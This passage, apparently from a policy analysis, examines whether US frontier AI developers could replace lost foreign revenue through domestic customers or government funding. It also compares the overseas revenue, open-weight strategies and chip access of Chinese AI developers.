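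The harder limit may be the number of people available to give the models work. If AI agents worked around the clock, Sunday's share of weekly use would be close to a seventh, or about 14 percent. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that it fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, slightly below Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions. Menlo found that agents generate 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. That is compatible with the low Sunday share if employees start most of the agents during the working week. Domestic demand could grow much faster once companies trust agents to find their own work, but Ramp's evidence suggests that few did by the autumn of 2026.

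### American consumers

Consumers are a smaller source of replacement revenue. OpenAI had about $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, more than half of it from businesses (Rike and Buchanan 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*), so consumers worldwide paid less than $5 billion. If Americans supplied 38 percent of that, as they did of spending in the ChatGPT mobile app, they paid less than $1.9 billion, a rate of under $8 billion a year. They would have to spend about three and a half times as much as they do now to replace OpenAI's foreign sales of perhaps $19 billion a year.

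Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year more in value from generative AI than they paid for it, a consumer surplus that had grown 54 percent in a year. Anthropic and OpenAI could replace all their foreign sales by collecting a quarter of that surplus through higher prices or advertising. But they would struggle to do so while Google and others offer similar products for free, and part of the surplus comes from those rivals' products.

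### Using the models instead of selling them

A developer that can't sell its freed capacity could use it to run more experiments, or have its models write more of its software or work on better chips. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop," in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. The company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, so it would have a use for the chips even if no American customer wanted them.

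Chips used by Anthropic's own researchers bring in no revenue until somebody buys the result, though they can save money sooner by cutting other costs. But losing foreign customers would leave Anthropic with about $17 billion a year less to spend, and all its costs apart from compute, stock-based pay and donations total only about $18 billion a year. To close the gap, its models would have to replace nearly all its staff, marketing and payments to cloud companies. Even very capable models could not do that, because Amazon would still take its share of sales.

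A developer could also sell what its models make, such as a drug or a chip design, instead of access to the models. These products might sell abroad even during a boycott of American AI, since patients are unlikely to refuse a cancer drug just because it was discovered with American software. Drugs take years to test, though, and Sacra finds no significant, separately disclosed revenue from scientific research at Anthropic. Anthropic's 15-person chip team uses Claude for design work, but the company has announced no chip-design product for customers.

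Software is quicker to bring to market, but a developer that sells it competes with its own customers. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic introduced its own legal product.

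## Whether the state could pay instead

The US government spends about $42 billion every two days, roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI together earn from foreign customers in a year. It could afford to replace that revenue if American businesses were slow to do so. It is less clear that the government would, because Congress has to approve most of the money and the government has so far paid frontier developers very little.

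### The size of the bill

To keep a developer's research going, the government wouldn't have to replace every dollar of foreign sales. Without its foreign customers, Anthropic would have about $17 billion a year less to spend. The same deductions applied to OpenAI's foreign sales of perhaps $19 billion give another $14 billion, or $31 billion for the two companies. (OpenAI's part is probably too high, because the company would also save the cost of serving its many free users abroad.)

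The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1,072.7 billion for the military in fiscal year 2027. The committee puts this at 3.22 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $33.3 trillion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* reports that the atomic bomb and the moon landings each cost 0.4 percent of GDP in their most expensive year. That share of today's GDP is about $133 billion.

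| | Billions of dollars a year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Funds Anthropic would lose without foreign customers | 17 | 0.05% |
| Funds Anthropic and OpenAI would lose together | 31 | 0.09% |
| Foreign sales of both companies | 42 | 0.13% |
| Compute spending of both companies, 2026 pace | 89 | 0.27% |
| Manhattan Project or Apollo in its peak year, at today's GDP | 133 | 0.40% |
| Military research and testing, Senate bill | 203 | 0.61% |
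| Planned compute spending of both companies, 2028 to 2030 | 236 | 0.71% |
| Whole military budget, Senate bill | 1,073 | 3.22% |

The figure for military research comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. The figure for 2026 compute is the sum of Anthropic's third-quarter pace of $39 billion a year and OpenAI's $50 billion. For 2028 to 2030, Anthropic's existing contracts average about $116 billion a year, and OpenAI's planned $600 billion comes to $120 billion a year if spread evenly over five years.

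Relative to the size of the economy, replacing the funds lost to a foreign boycott would therefore cost less than a quarter of what the United States spent on the moon landings. Paying the two companies' whole compute bill at the end of the decade would cost almost twice as much as Apollo at its peak, and more than all military research and testing. Making up for a boycott would thus require a moderately large new program. If private investors also left and the government had to keep the developers going, it would need to spend on a scale the United States has never matched in peacetime for a single technology.

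Federal spending is another way to scale the historical projects. The Manhattan Project took 1.0 percent of it in its peak year, and Apollo took 2.2 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *President's FY2027 Budget Request in Historical Context* (2026) puts federal spending in 2026 at about 23.5 percent of GDP, which is $7.8 trillion. The same shares today would be $78 billion and about $170 billion, both well above the $31 billion.

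Adjusting only for inflation makes the old projects look much smaller. The Manhattan Project cost $22 billion in total in 2008 dollars, or perhaps $33 billion today, which is less than Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. This comparison is a better measure of how much richer the country has become than of what it could afford.

### Purchases

The simplest way for the state to pay a developer is to buy its product. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns $200 million in about 26 hours. The four companies would receive the full $800 million only if the office used every option in the contracts (Breaking Defense 2025).

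The awards paid for prototypes. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build tools for uses from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting", and these tools became the basis for the AI that the military now runs on its classified networks.

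Military use has since spread, though not for every developer. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon announced that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its portal for ordinary staff (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic, meanwhile, was losing business because of its dispute with the Pentagon, which expected to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

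GenAI.mil is open to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. If the Pentagon bought each of them a $20 monthly subscription, it would pay $720 million a year, about 2 percent of the $31 billion. But if it spent as much per person as the top tenth of businesses on Ramp, $801 a month, it would pay $29 billion. Purchases could therefore replace most of the lost funds, if soldiers and clerks found as much work for the models as the employees of well-funded technology companies do. (The developers would also have to serve all these users, so somewhat less than $29 billion would be left for research.)

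Civilian agencies have paid even less. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of access for $1. The developers presumably hoped to charge normal prices later, but for that year they were subsidizing the government.

### Research programs and government computers

A research grant pays for a project rather than a product. The main federal program for AI in science is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It connects the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. In December the department announced more than $320 million for related work. It also announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

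Most of this money goes to national laboratories and universities. The developers get scientific data and a chance to sell their models. These may eventually be worth a good deal, but they do not pay for chips now. Ordinary research budgets are also too small to support a developer. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, has about $9 billion a year for all fields of science combined.

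Federal research spending reached about 2 percent of GDP in the mid-1960s, according to a passage quoted in Nintil's *US Federal R&D spending decline*, and fell to around 0.7 percent over the next fifty years. Two percent of today's GDP is $666 billion, which would cover the $236 billion a year that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to spend on compute at the end of the decade and leave $430 billion for other research.

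The government could also buy the chips itself and let a developer use them. The Energy Department plans a machine called Solstice with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but SpaceX has 550,000 chips at one site. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, has asked for much more. Its *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in fiscal 2027. This one budget line is larger than Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined foreign sales.

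Developers might receive little of this money. The request is mainly for government-owned computers, some in shipping containers that the military can move close to the fighting. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan, probably part of the same request, for data centers secure enough to handle classified information. Nvidia and construction companies would earn most of the money. But the request also covers some facilities that contractors would own and operate, and a developer could be one of them. The government could also let a developer train models on government machines, much as private contractors run the nuclear weapons laboratories for the Energy Department.

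### Loans and guarantees

Under a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay a developer's lenders if the developer cannot. The developer can then borrow more, at a lower interest rate. Guarantees appeal to politicians because the budget records only the expected losses, called the credit subsidy. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital already has authority to lend up to $200 billion, and the Pentagon has requested $20 billion in credit subsidy to support that lending, or ten cents per dollar lent.

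At that rate, guaranteeing the $36 billion that lenders might provide for Anthropic's Google chips would have a budget cost of $3.6 billion. If the guarantee lowered the interest rate from 9 to 6 percent (both rates are assumptions), it would save about $1.1 billion a year in interest. A guarantee helps a developer through a bad year, but the developer still needs customers to repay the $36 billion.

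In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's chips. She withdrew the remark within hours. The next day David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI and that if one of the country's five or more frontier developers failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, although it had discussed them for chip factories.

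Sacks's argument is good when a single developer fails because of its own mistakes. It is much weaker for a foreign boycott of American AI, which would hurt all the developers at once and leave no healthy rival to take over.

The federal government has been more willing to lend to the industry's suppliers than to AI developers themselves. Later that month, the Energy Department lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity for its data centers. Loans like this one help developers get power sooner, and officials don't have to defend lending to OpenAI.

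### Equity stakes

A developer can also sell part of itself to the government. In August 2025 the United States took just under 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion that it had, in effect, already promised to give the company. Of this, $5.7 billion came from grants that the government had awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion came from a separate award for making secure chips.

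In June 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He wanted to make the American people rich, according to Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", while Anthropic was staying out. In early July, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting each leading company give the government 5 percent. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

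These proposals would not replace lost sales. A developer that donates shares gets no money for them, and its other shareholders own a smaller part of the company. To replace that revenue, the government would have to buy new shares at close to the market price, as the public did in Anthropic's IPO. The Pentagon has requested $1.0 billion for a fund that can take stakes in many kinds of companies. If the fund spent all of it on Anthropic shares at the IPO price, it would own less than 0.1% of the company.

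### Tax relief, land and compulsory orders

Tax relief lets a developer keep more of what it earns. A law Trump signed in July 2025 lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of domestic research and of equipment such as servers. These deductions are worth little to a company with no taxable profit. Developers also rent most of their chips, so the relief for equipment goes to cloud companies, which may or may not pass it on through lower rents.

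In October 2025, OpenAI asked the government to extend the tax credit for chip factories to data centers and AI servers. The credit is worth 35 percent of a company's investment, and the government pays it in cash to companies that owe no tax. OpenAI and Anthropic now spend $89 billion a year on compute, and 35 percent of that is $31 billion, almost exactly the funds they would lose without foreign customers. The true value would be lower because part of the $89 billion pays for electricity and staff, and the money would again go first to the data centers' owners. Still, this looks like the easiest way for the state to replace most of the lost money. Congress would have to pass it only once, and could present it as support for American construction rather than a rescue of two AI companies.

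The government can also offer land and electricity. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private data centers: the Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Companies would build there at their own expense. They would mostly gain time, through quicker permits and existing power lines. That helps a company as short of compute as Anthropic, but a developer that has just lost a third of its customers would need new chips less urgently than before.

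Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can require companies to fill orders for national defense before any others. It could order Nvidia or a cloud company to supply a particular developer first, even if the company didn't want to, but someone would still have to pay for the chips. The act also lets the government make purchases and loans to expand production. The Pentagon has requested $23.6 billion for these in 2027, but for things like missile parts, castings, batteries and chip packaging.

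The same law could also make a developer poorer by forcing it to serve the military ahead of customers who pay more. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the law against Anthropic to obtain Claude without the company's restrictions, and he did not offer the company any chips.

### The case that the money would come

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for state involvement in a 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to surpass human researchers within a few years and to become decisive for military power. Once officials understood this, he thought, they would not leave the technology to a start-up in San Francisco. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running a national effort, which he called "the Project", with the leading developers working for it under military-grade security.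 Spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo had peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP each, he noted, which he found surprisingly small.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, made a similar program its top recommendation. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and to give their orders the highest priority rating in the defense supply system. That would come close to directly replacing commercial revenue. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a national project on the scale of Apollo could train a model by the end of 2027 with about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4. Patell and Guest cite Aschenbrenner and later works by Anderson-Samways and by Harris and Harris for the possibility that the government and the developers will grow closer.

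History supports the claim that governments release money quickly in emergencies. The original estimate for the atomic bomb was about $148 million, and the final cost was $2.2 billion. In February 1944 congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department a blank check for a project they knew almost nothing about. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* finds that no other government program matches the spending of the Second World War, when the United States spent a little over $5 trillion on defense in 2019 dollars.

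The government has also committed large sums quickly without a world war. On March 27, 2020, early in the pandemic, Congress created a program of forgivable loans for small businesses. By April 16 the program had committed all of its $349 billion, more than eleven times what Anthropic and OpenAI would lose in a year.

### The case that it would not

The Pentagon's AI plans show how difficult it is to fund AI through ordinary budgets. All $46 billion for AI infrastructure is in a $350 billion package that Republicans hoped to pass without Democratic votes. *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* (Rainey, 2026) reports that by late October, officials were planning for a total military budget of about $1.1 trillion instead of the $1.5 trillion the administration wanted. In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350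 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary budget, with priority for missile defense, drones and munitions. Any AI infrastructure has to compete with these for money, and the military used up many of its missiles in the war with Iran. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) had warned in July that the White House's ambitions for AI exceeded its budget. The whole government is operating on temporary funding that runs out on December 11.

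The federal deficit makes it harder for the state to pay. The government expects to spend 23.5 percent of GDP in 2026 and collect 17.1 percent, so it is borrowing more than $2 trillion a year. Spending another $31 billion would increase that borrowing by about 1.5 percent, so the deficit alone would be unlikely to prevent the spending. It would be a greater obstacle to the larger sums needed at the end of the decade.

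Public funding also tends to fall faster than a developer's bills. The Congressional Research Service found that spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo rose and fell rapidly. NASA received more than 4 percent of the federal budget in 1966 and about 1 percent a decade later. Anthropic owes about half of its $895 billion in commitments after 2030, when there will be a different president and at least two new Congresses.

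The government was also the only customer for the atomic bomb and the moon rocket. AI has paying private customers, so members of Congress can reasonably ask why the government should pay for something the market was supposed to fund. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support energy projects that private companies thought too risky, but it lasted only until 1986. By then oil was cheap again, and the Reagan administration had never liked the corporation.

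Even when Congress approves subsidies, payment can be slow. It passed subsidies for chip factories in August 2022, but Intel's main award wasn't final until November 2024. By August 2025, the company had received $2.2 billion. A developer in OpenAI's position, with large commitments and more fundraising to do, might not survive such a long wait.

The companies could also resist. In 2018 Google let a military AI contract lapse after thousands of employees protested. Today's developers have foreign staff and investors, and founders who want to keep control. But resistance looks like the weakest of these obstacles. OpenAI has already offered the government shares, and Google now supplies the Pentagon's portal. Few companies refuse tax credits, and one that had lost a third of its revenue would be in a poor position to refuse other help.

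The two sides disagree more about whether officials will see an emergency than about budgets. If officials do see one, the government could easily fund $31 billion a year, and even the larger sums are possible. Otherwise, Congress will probably provide a few billion dollars in purchases, some loans to power companies and perhaps a tax credit.

The possibility of state funding weakens the argument that foreign revenue restrains governments. A government that considers using AI against a rival despite the risk of a boycott presumably thinks AI is extremely important. Such a government is also the most likely to pay for its developers' compute, so foreign revenue would be easiest to replace in the cases where restraint matters most. It would be harder to replace after a minor or careless act, such as a badly designed export rule, when nobody in Congress felt any urgency.

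Even if Congress were slow to act, Anthropic could cover a loss of $17 billion a year in the meantime with its IPO proceeds and existing cash.

### Who bears the loss once the state pays

State funding would change who wants to keep foreign customers, in ways that depend on the terms of the funding. Suppose Anthropic loses its foreign customers and the $17 billion a year they provide.

| Arrangement | Anthropic's loss | The government's loss |
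|---|---|---|
| No state funding | $17 billion a year | At most $3.6 billion a year in tax |
| Fixed government contract | $17 billion a year | At most $3.6 billion a year in tax |
| Government promises to make up lost funds | None | $17 billion a year |
| Government owns 5 percent | $17 billion a year | The tax, plus about $25 billion in share value |

The last row assumes that Anthropic's value falls by a third from its $1.5 trillion at the IPO, when the government's 5 percent would have been worth $75 billion.

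A developer with a fixed government contract still loses money when foreign customers leave, so it still has a reason to lobby for them. It would probably lobby less forcefully, though, to protect the contract. If the government covered the whole loss, the developer would have no financial reason to lobby for those customers.

But the loss would then appear in the federal budget, where officials would find it hard to ignore. State funding could make the government care more about foreign sales, while the company cared less. Altman's proposed 5 percent stake would be the cheapest way to do this, since the government would lose far more from a collapse in the shares than from lost taxes. It would work only if officials watched the share price, and they would probably make a decision about a cyberattack without waiting for the Treasury's opinion.

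### Whether a state-funded developer would still sell abroad

Companies that live on public money often sell abroad anyway. Lockheed Martin earns most of its revenue from the US government and also sells its F-35 fighter to many other countries. The main economic reason is that development costs the same however many aircraft a company builds. If it costs *D* to develop an aircraft and *m* to build each one, the average cost of *n* aircraft is

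*D*/*n* + *m*.

Suppose development costs $20 billion and each aircraft costs $80 million to build. If the home air force buys 200, each costs $180 million, including development. If foreigners buy another 200 at the average price, the cost of each falls to $130 million, and the home government saves $10 billion. The government therefore has its own reason to help the company export.

AI developers have an even stronger reason to sell abroad. Anthropic spends more than twice as much on other compute, mostly for research and training, as on compute for serving customers. It would still have to do most of that research if the US military were its only customer. A government that paid for a frontier model would save a lot of money by letting foreign customers share the cost, and might well insist on it.

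The government has still given up exports when it thought security required it. In 1998 Congress banned foreign sales of the F-22, the most advanced American fighter, to protect its stealth technology. Japan later wanted to buy it, but the ban stayed in place. The air force ended up with 187 operational aircraft at a very high cost each. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 program for buying a Russian air defense system. Turkey had planned to buy about 100 aircraft, and the Pentagon expected to spend more than $500 million replacing the parts that Turkish factories made. If the government treated AI the same way, it would sell older or weaker models abroad and keep the best ones at home.

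Selling weapons abroad also gives companies little reason to want peace. Sales through the US government's main arms export program rose from $80.9 billion in fiscal 2023 to $117.9 billion in fiscal 2024, largely because the war in Ukraine had frightened American allies. A developer that came to depend on sales to allied armies could likewise earn more foreign revenue when its government's relations with China worsened.

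Civilian customers would be more likely to leave. A German hospital that already worries about the US government's influence over Claude would worry more if that government owned part of Anthropic or paid for its chips. Since 2023, the European Commission has also been able to bar companies from large public contracts if foreign subsidies give them an unfair advantage. State money could therefore replace some foreign sales but cause the developer to lose others.

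## Chinese developers and their overseas revenue

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI developers listed in Hong Kong, had combined revenue of about $259 million in the first half of 2026. Anthropic took in that much every day and a half in the third quarter. China's developers have therefore built models only a few months behind the leading American ones with very little money from customers at home or abroad.

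### Revenue from outside China

MiniMax, which is based in Shanghai, sells access to its models and runs consumer apps such as the video generator Hailuo AI. According to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), 60.8 percent of its $116.6 million in revenue came from outside mainland China, down from 71.8 percent a year earlier. The share fell because sales in mainland China more than quintupled, while revenue from elsewhere more than tripled, to $70.8 million. In July, before these results came out, the brokerage KGI (2026) still put the overseas share at over 70 percent.

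Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, earns much more of its revenue in China. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under the company's previous registered name, says the business covers 218 countries and regions but that revenue came substantially from customers in China. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that overseas revenue was 11.6 percent of the total in the first half of 2025 and included 17.9 million yuan ($2.5 million) from Southeast Asia.

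CGTN's 11.1 percent appears to cover only revenue from models that Z.ai installed on customers' own servers, because 17.9 million yuan is 11.1 percent of that revenue but 9.4 percent of the total. The rest of Z.ai's revenue came from cloud services, and CGTN doesn't give those customers' locations. The overall foreign share was therefore between 10 percent, if all the cloud customers were Chinese, and 25 percent, if none were.

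That range may already be out of date. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that cloud services grew from 15 to 86.5 percent of revenue in a year, but doesn't break revenue down by country. The foreign share has probably risen, because customers abroad can buy a cloud subscription much more easily than an installation.

| Company | Foreign share of revenue | Period | Basis |
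|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 60.8% | First half of 2026 | Company accounts |
| Z.ai | 10% to 25% | First half of 2025 | Calculated from CGTN and company accounts |
| Moonshot | More than half | Early 2026 | Chinese press reports |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | — | No published accounts |
| Alibaba | About 13% | Year to March 2025 | International shopping division, from annual results |
| ByteDance | About 25% | 2024 | Press reports of unpublished accounts |

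The figures for Alibaba and ByteDance, like those for Amazon and Meta, mostly measure businesses other than AI, in this case online shopping and TikTok. ByteDance's figure also predates January 2026, when the company gave up control of TikTok's American business. Moonshot's overseas share is more relevant because the company sells little except its Kimi models, but it is based on reports from the weeks after one successful release.

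### The economics of free weights

Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai publish the weights, or trained parameters, of many of their models. A foreign company can download the weights and run the model itself, or pay a cloud company to run it, and in either case the developer may receive no revenue.

Suppose foreign businesses spend $100 million a year on running an open model. They pay $80 million to American and European cloud companies that host copies of it, and $20 million to the developer for its own service. The developer would report $20 million of foreign revenue, a fifth of what foreign businesses spend on using its model.

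In March 2026, the American coding company Cursor acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which it used through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company. Moonshot called this an authorized commercial partnership but did not say what it was paid. Under the standard license for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, the largest commercial users only had to display the model's name.

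A developer can still make money from a model it has given away, because running a large model well is difficult. Most customers would rather pay for each request than rent and manage dozens of chips. Z.ai roughly doubled the average price of access to its models between the start of 2026 and the end of August, while use of its platform rose more than fortyfold. It also sells monthly coding subscriptions and still charges large organizations to install and adapt models on their own computers. Alibaba can give more away, since a company that adopts its free Qwen models may then rent servers from its cloud division.

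The developers also expect benefits that don't appear as revenue. Z.ai argues that models get feedback from real work through wide distribution. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, said on an earnings call that openness attracts outside developers, according to *China AI Startup MiniMax Charts Global Expansion on Strong Domestic Growth*. Free weights are also inexpensive advertising for a small company that has no sales force in a country such as Germany.

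Foreign customers therefore have less power to restrain Beijing. A German company that objects to something China has done can stop using Kimi, but Moonshot loses no sales if the company was running a downloaded copy. The company also has less reason to stop, because Beijing cannot switch off that copy.

### What Beijing encourages and what it forbids

Chinese officials welcome the use of Chinese models abroad. In *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026), the Beijing government celebrated Z.ai's stock market listing and international investors' interest. According to CGTN, Z.ai also leads an alliance that aims to build nationally controlled AI systems with ten Southeast Asian countries and ten countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of overseas infrastructure investment. The alliance resembles the American AI exports program, though Z.ai's $2.5 million from Southeast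 Asia suggests that it had brought in very little money by mid-2025.

The Chinese government is much stricter about companies and technology leaving the country. Since 2020, exporters have needed a license for several kinds of AI technology, including the recommendation algorithms behind TikTok. The rules have not stopped developers from publishing model weights.

The clearest recent case is Manus, which makes an AI agent that carries out tasks for users. Its founders started the company in China and moved it to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. China's Commerce Ministry opened a review in January 2026, and in April the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

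Manus did not serve customers in mainland China, so almost all its revenue was foreign. By its own account, its revenue was running at more than $100 million a year when Meta made its offer, more than MiniMax earned in all of 2025. Beijing was evidently willing to disrupt one of the most successful Chinese-founded AI businesses abroad to keep its people and technology from an American company. But Manus built its product on other companies' models, so the case is better evidence of how Beijing treats acquisitions than of how it would treat a frontier developer's sales.

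Manus also shows that moving abroad may not put a developer beyond Beijing's reach. The Chinese government can still put pressure on a company that moves to Singapore if its founders have family, staff or property in China.

### Stock markets, state funds and parent companies

MiniMax would be the most exposed of these companies to a loss of foreign customers, but even MiniMax would have little trouble surviving it. In the first half of 2026, the company spent 82 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers. If foreign customers cost the same to serve as everyone else, and MiniMax could avoid that cost when they left, it would lose about $13 million in half a year, equal to 4 percent of its research and development spending. If it could avoid none of that cost, it would lose all $71 million of its foreign revenue, equal to 24 percent of that spending.

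MiniMax covered its costs mainly with investors' money. It had $1.3 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June, and Reuters' *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* reports that it raised another HK$16.04 billion (about $2.1 billion) by selling shares and bonds in July. Together, these sums would cover nearly five years of losses at the first-half rate. As with OpenAI, a boycott would do more damage if it came shortly before MiniMax next needed to raise money.

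Z.ai raised even more that July, when it sold shares for HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), 28 times its revenue for the previous six months.

Z.ai had state support before it raised money on the stock market. In March 2025, investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into the company, two and a half times its revenue that year. It also had 5.2 billion yuan of unused bank credit at the end of 2025, despite a 4.7 billion yuan loss. China's large banks are mostly state-owned, so the credit may reflect official favor as well as commercial judgment.

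Direct subsidies look smaller. Z.ai's balance sheet in June included 173 million yuan of deferred income, where Chinese technology companies often record government grants. Even if all of it came from grants, it equaled only 8 percent of the company's research spending in six months. Some Z.ai subsidiaries pay a reduced tax rate of 15 percent, and the company can deduct qualifying research costs twice, but neither tax break is worth much until the company makes a profit.

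Other help reaches developers indirectly. In 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers for renting computing power, and the Financial Times reported that several provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers using Chinese chips. A national AI fund started that year with 60 billion yuan to invest across the industry, which is more than 80 times Z.ai's 2025 revenue.

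Alibaba and ByteDance do not depend on overseas revenue to fund their AI work, because both can draw on profits from shopping or advertising, mostly earned in China. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and ByteDance reportedly planned to invest 160 billion yuan in 2026 alone. DeepSeek began inside High-Flyer, a hedge fund whose founder also runs DeepSeek. Moonshot has no parent company, but Alibaba invested about $800 million in it in the year to March 2024.

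### Losing foreign chips and losing foreign customers

On November 19, 2026, the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad. They had been doing so on a large scale because export controls covered chip shipments to China but not remote use. ByteDance, for example, reportedly planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies Chinese customers with computing power from Southeast Asian data centers and is suspected of diverting chips to China (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

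Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 B200s, so the planned Malaysian cluster would have more than 100 times the threshold amount. Sites that work as a single system count together toward the threshold.

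Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until about February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It does not prohibit buying a Chinese developer's services.

Losing chips and losing customers have nearly opposite effects on a developer that is short of compute. Suppose it has 1,000 chips, 400 of them rented in Malaysia.

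| Chips used for | Before | Foreign customers leave | Malaysian chips are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Domestic customers | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Research | 400 | 700 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 |

As at Anthropic, a Chinese developer that loses overseas customers can use the freed chips for research or for customers at home. A developer that loses the Malaysian chips would have to do less research and serve fewer customers. Losing customers also leaves less money to rent chips later, but investors currently pay most of that cost.

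Chinese developers seem to be short of compute. Z.ai reported that demand had exceeded supply since February 2026, and its prepayments, mainly for computing services, rose from 116 million yuan in December to 1.24 billion in June, which suggests it was worried about securing enough capacity. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centers.

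Chinese chips can replace some of the lost capacity. Mo and Baptista report in *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* that Z.ai is expanding its use of Chinese chips, and that the company says it now serves customers from a cluster of more than 100,000. The chips' limited memory made long documents especially difficult to handle. But Z.ai's evidence is mainly about answering requests, and training is probably harder to move to Chinese chips. A Chinese company might also stay under the American threshold by renting a few hundred chips in each of many unconnected data centers, which would work for serving customers but not for a large training run.

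Compute is therefore the tighter limit on Chinese developers for now, although the new rule has had little time to take effect and the United States may grant some licenses. A developer could also lose compute and overseas customers together. MiniMax may well serve its customers in Europe or America from data centers outside China, and if it lost access to the chips there, it might have to turn away customers who still wanted to pay.

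### Less reason for restraint than Washington has

Overseas AI revenue gives Beijing less reason for restraint than it gives Washington, mainly because Chinese developers earn so little of it. If they sold a combined $3 billion of AI services abroad each year, which is probably a high estimate, that would be less than 0.1 percent of China's exports. Anthropic's and OpenAI's foreign sales are more than 1 percent of American exports, and even those sales did not prevent the June ban.

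Beijing has also accepted greater harm to its developers for other reasons. It has restricted their purchases of Nvidia chips, partly to support Chinese chipmakers, although developers need those chips more than they need foreign customers. A Chinese developer harmed by a government decision could complain only in private. It is hard to imagine Moonshot suing the People's Liberation Army, as Anthropic sued the Pentagon.

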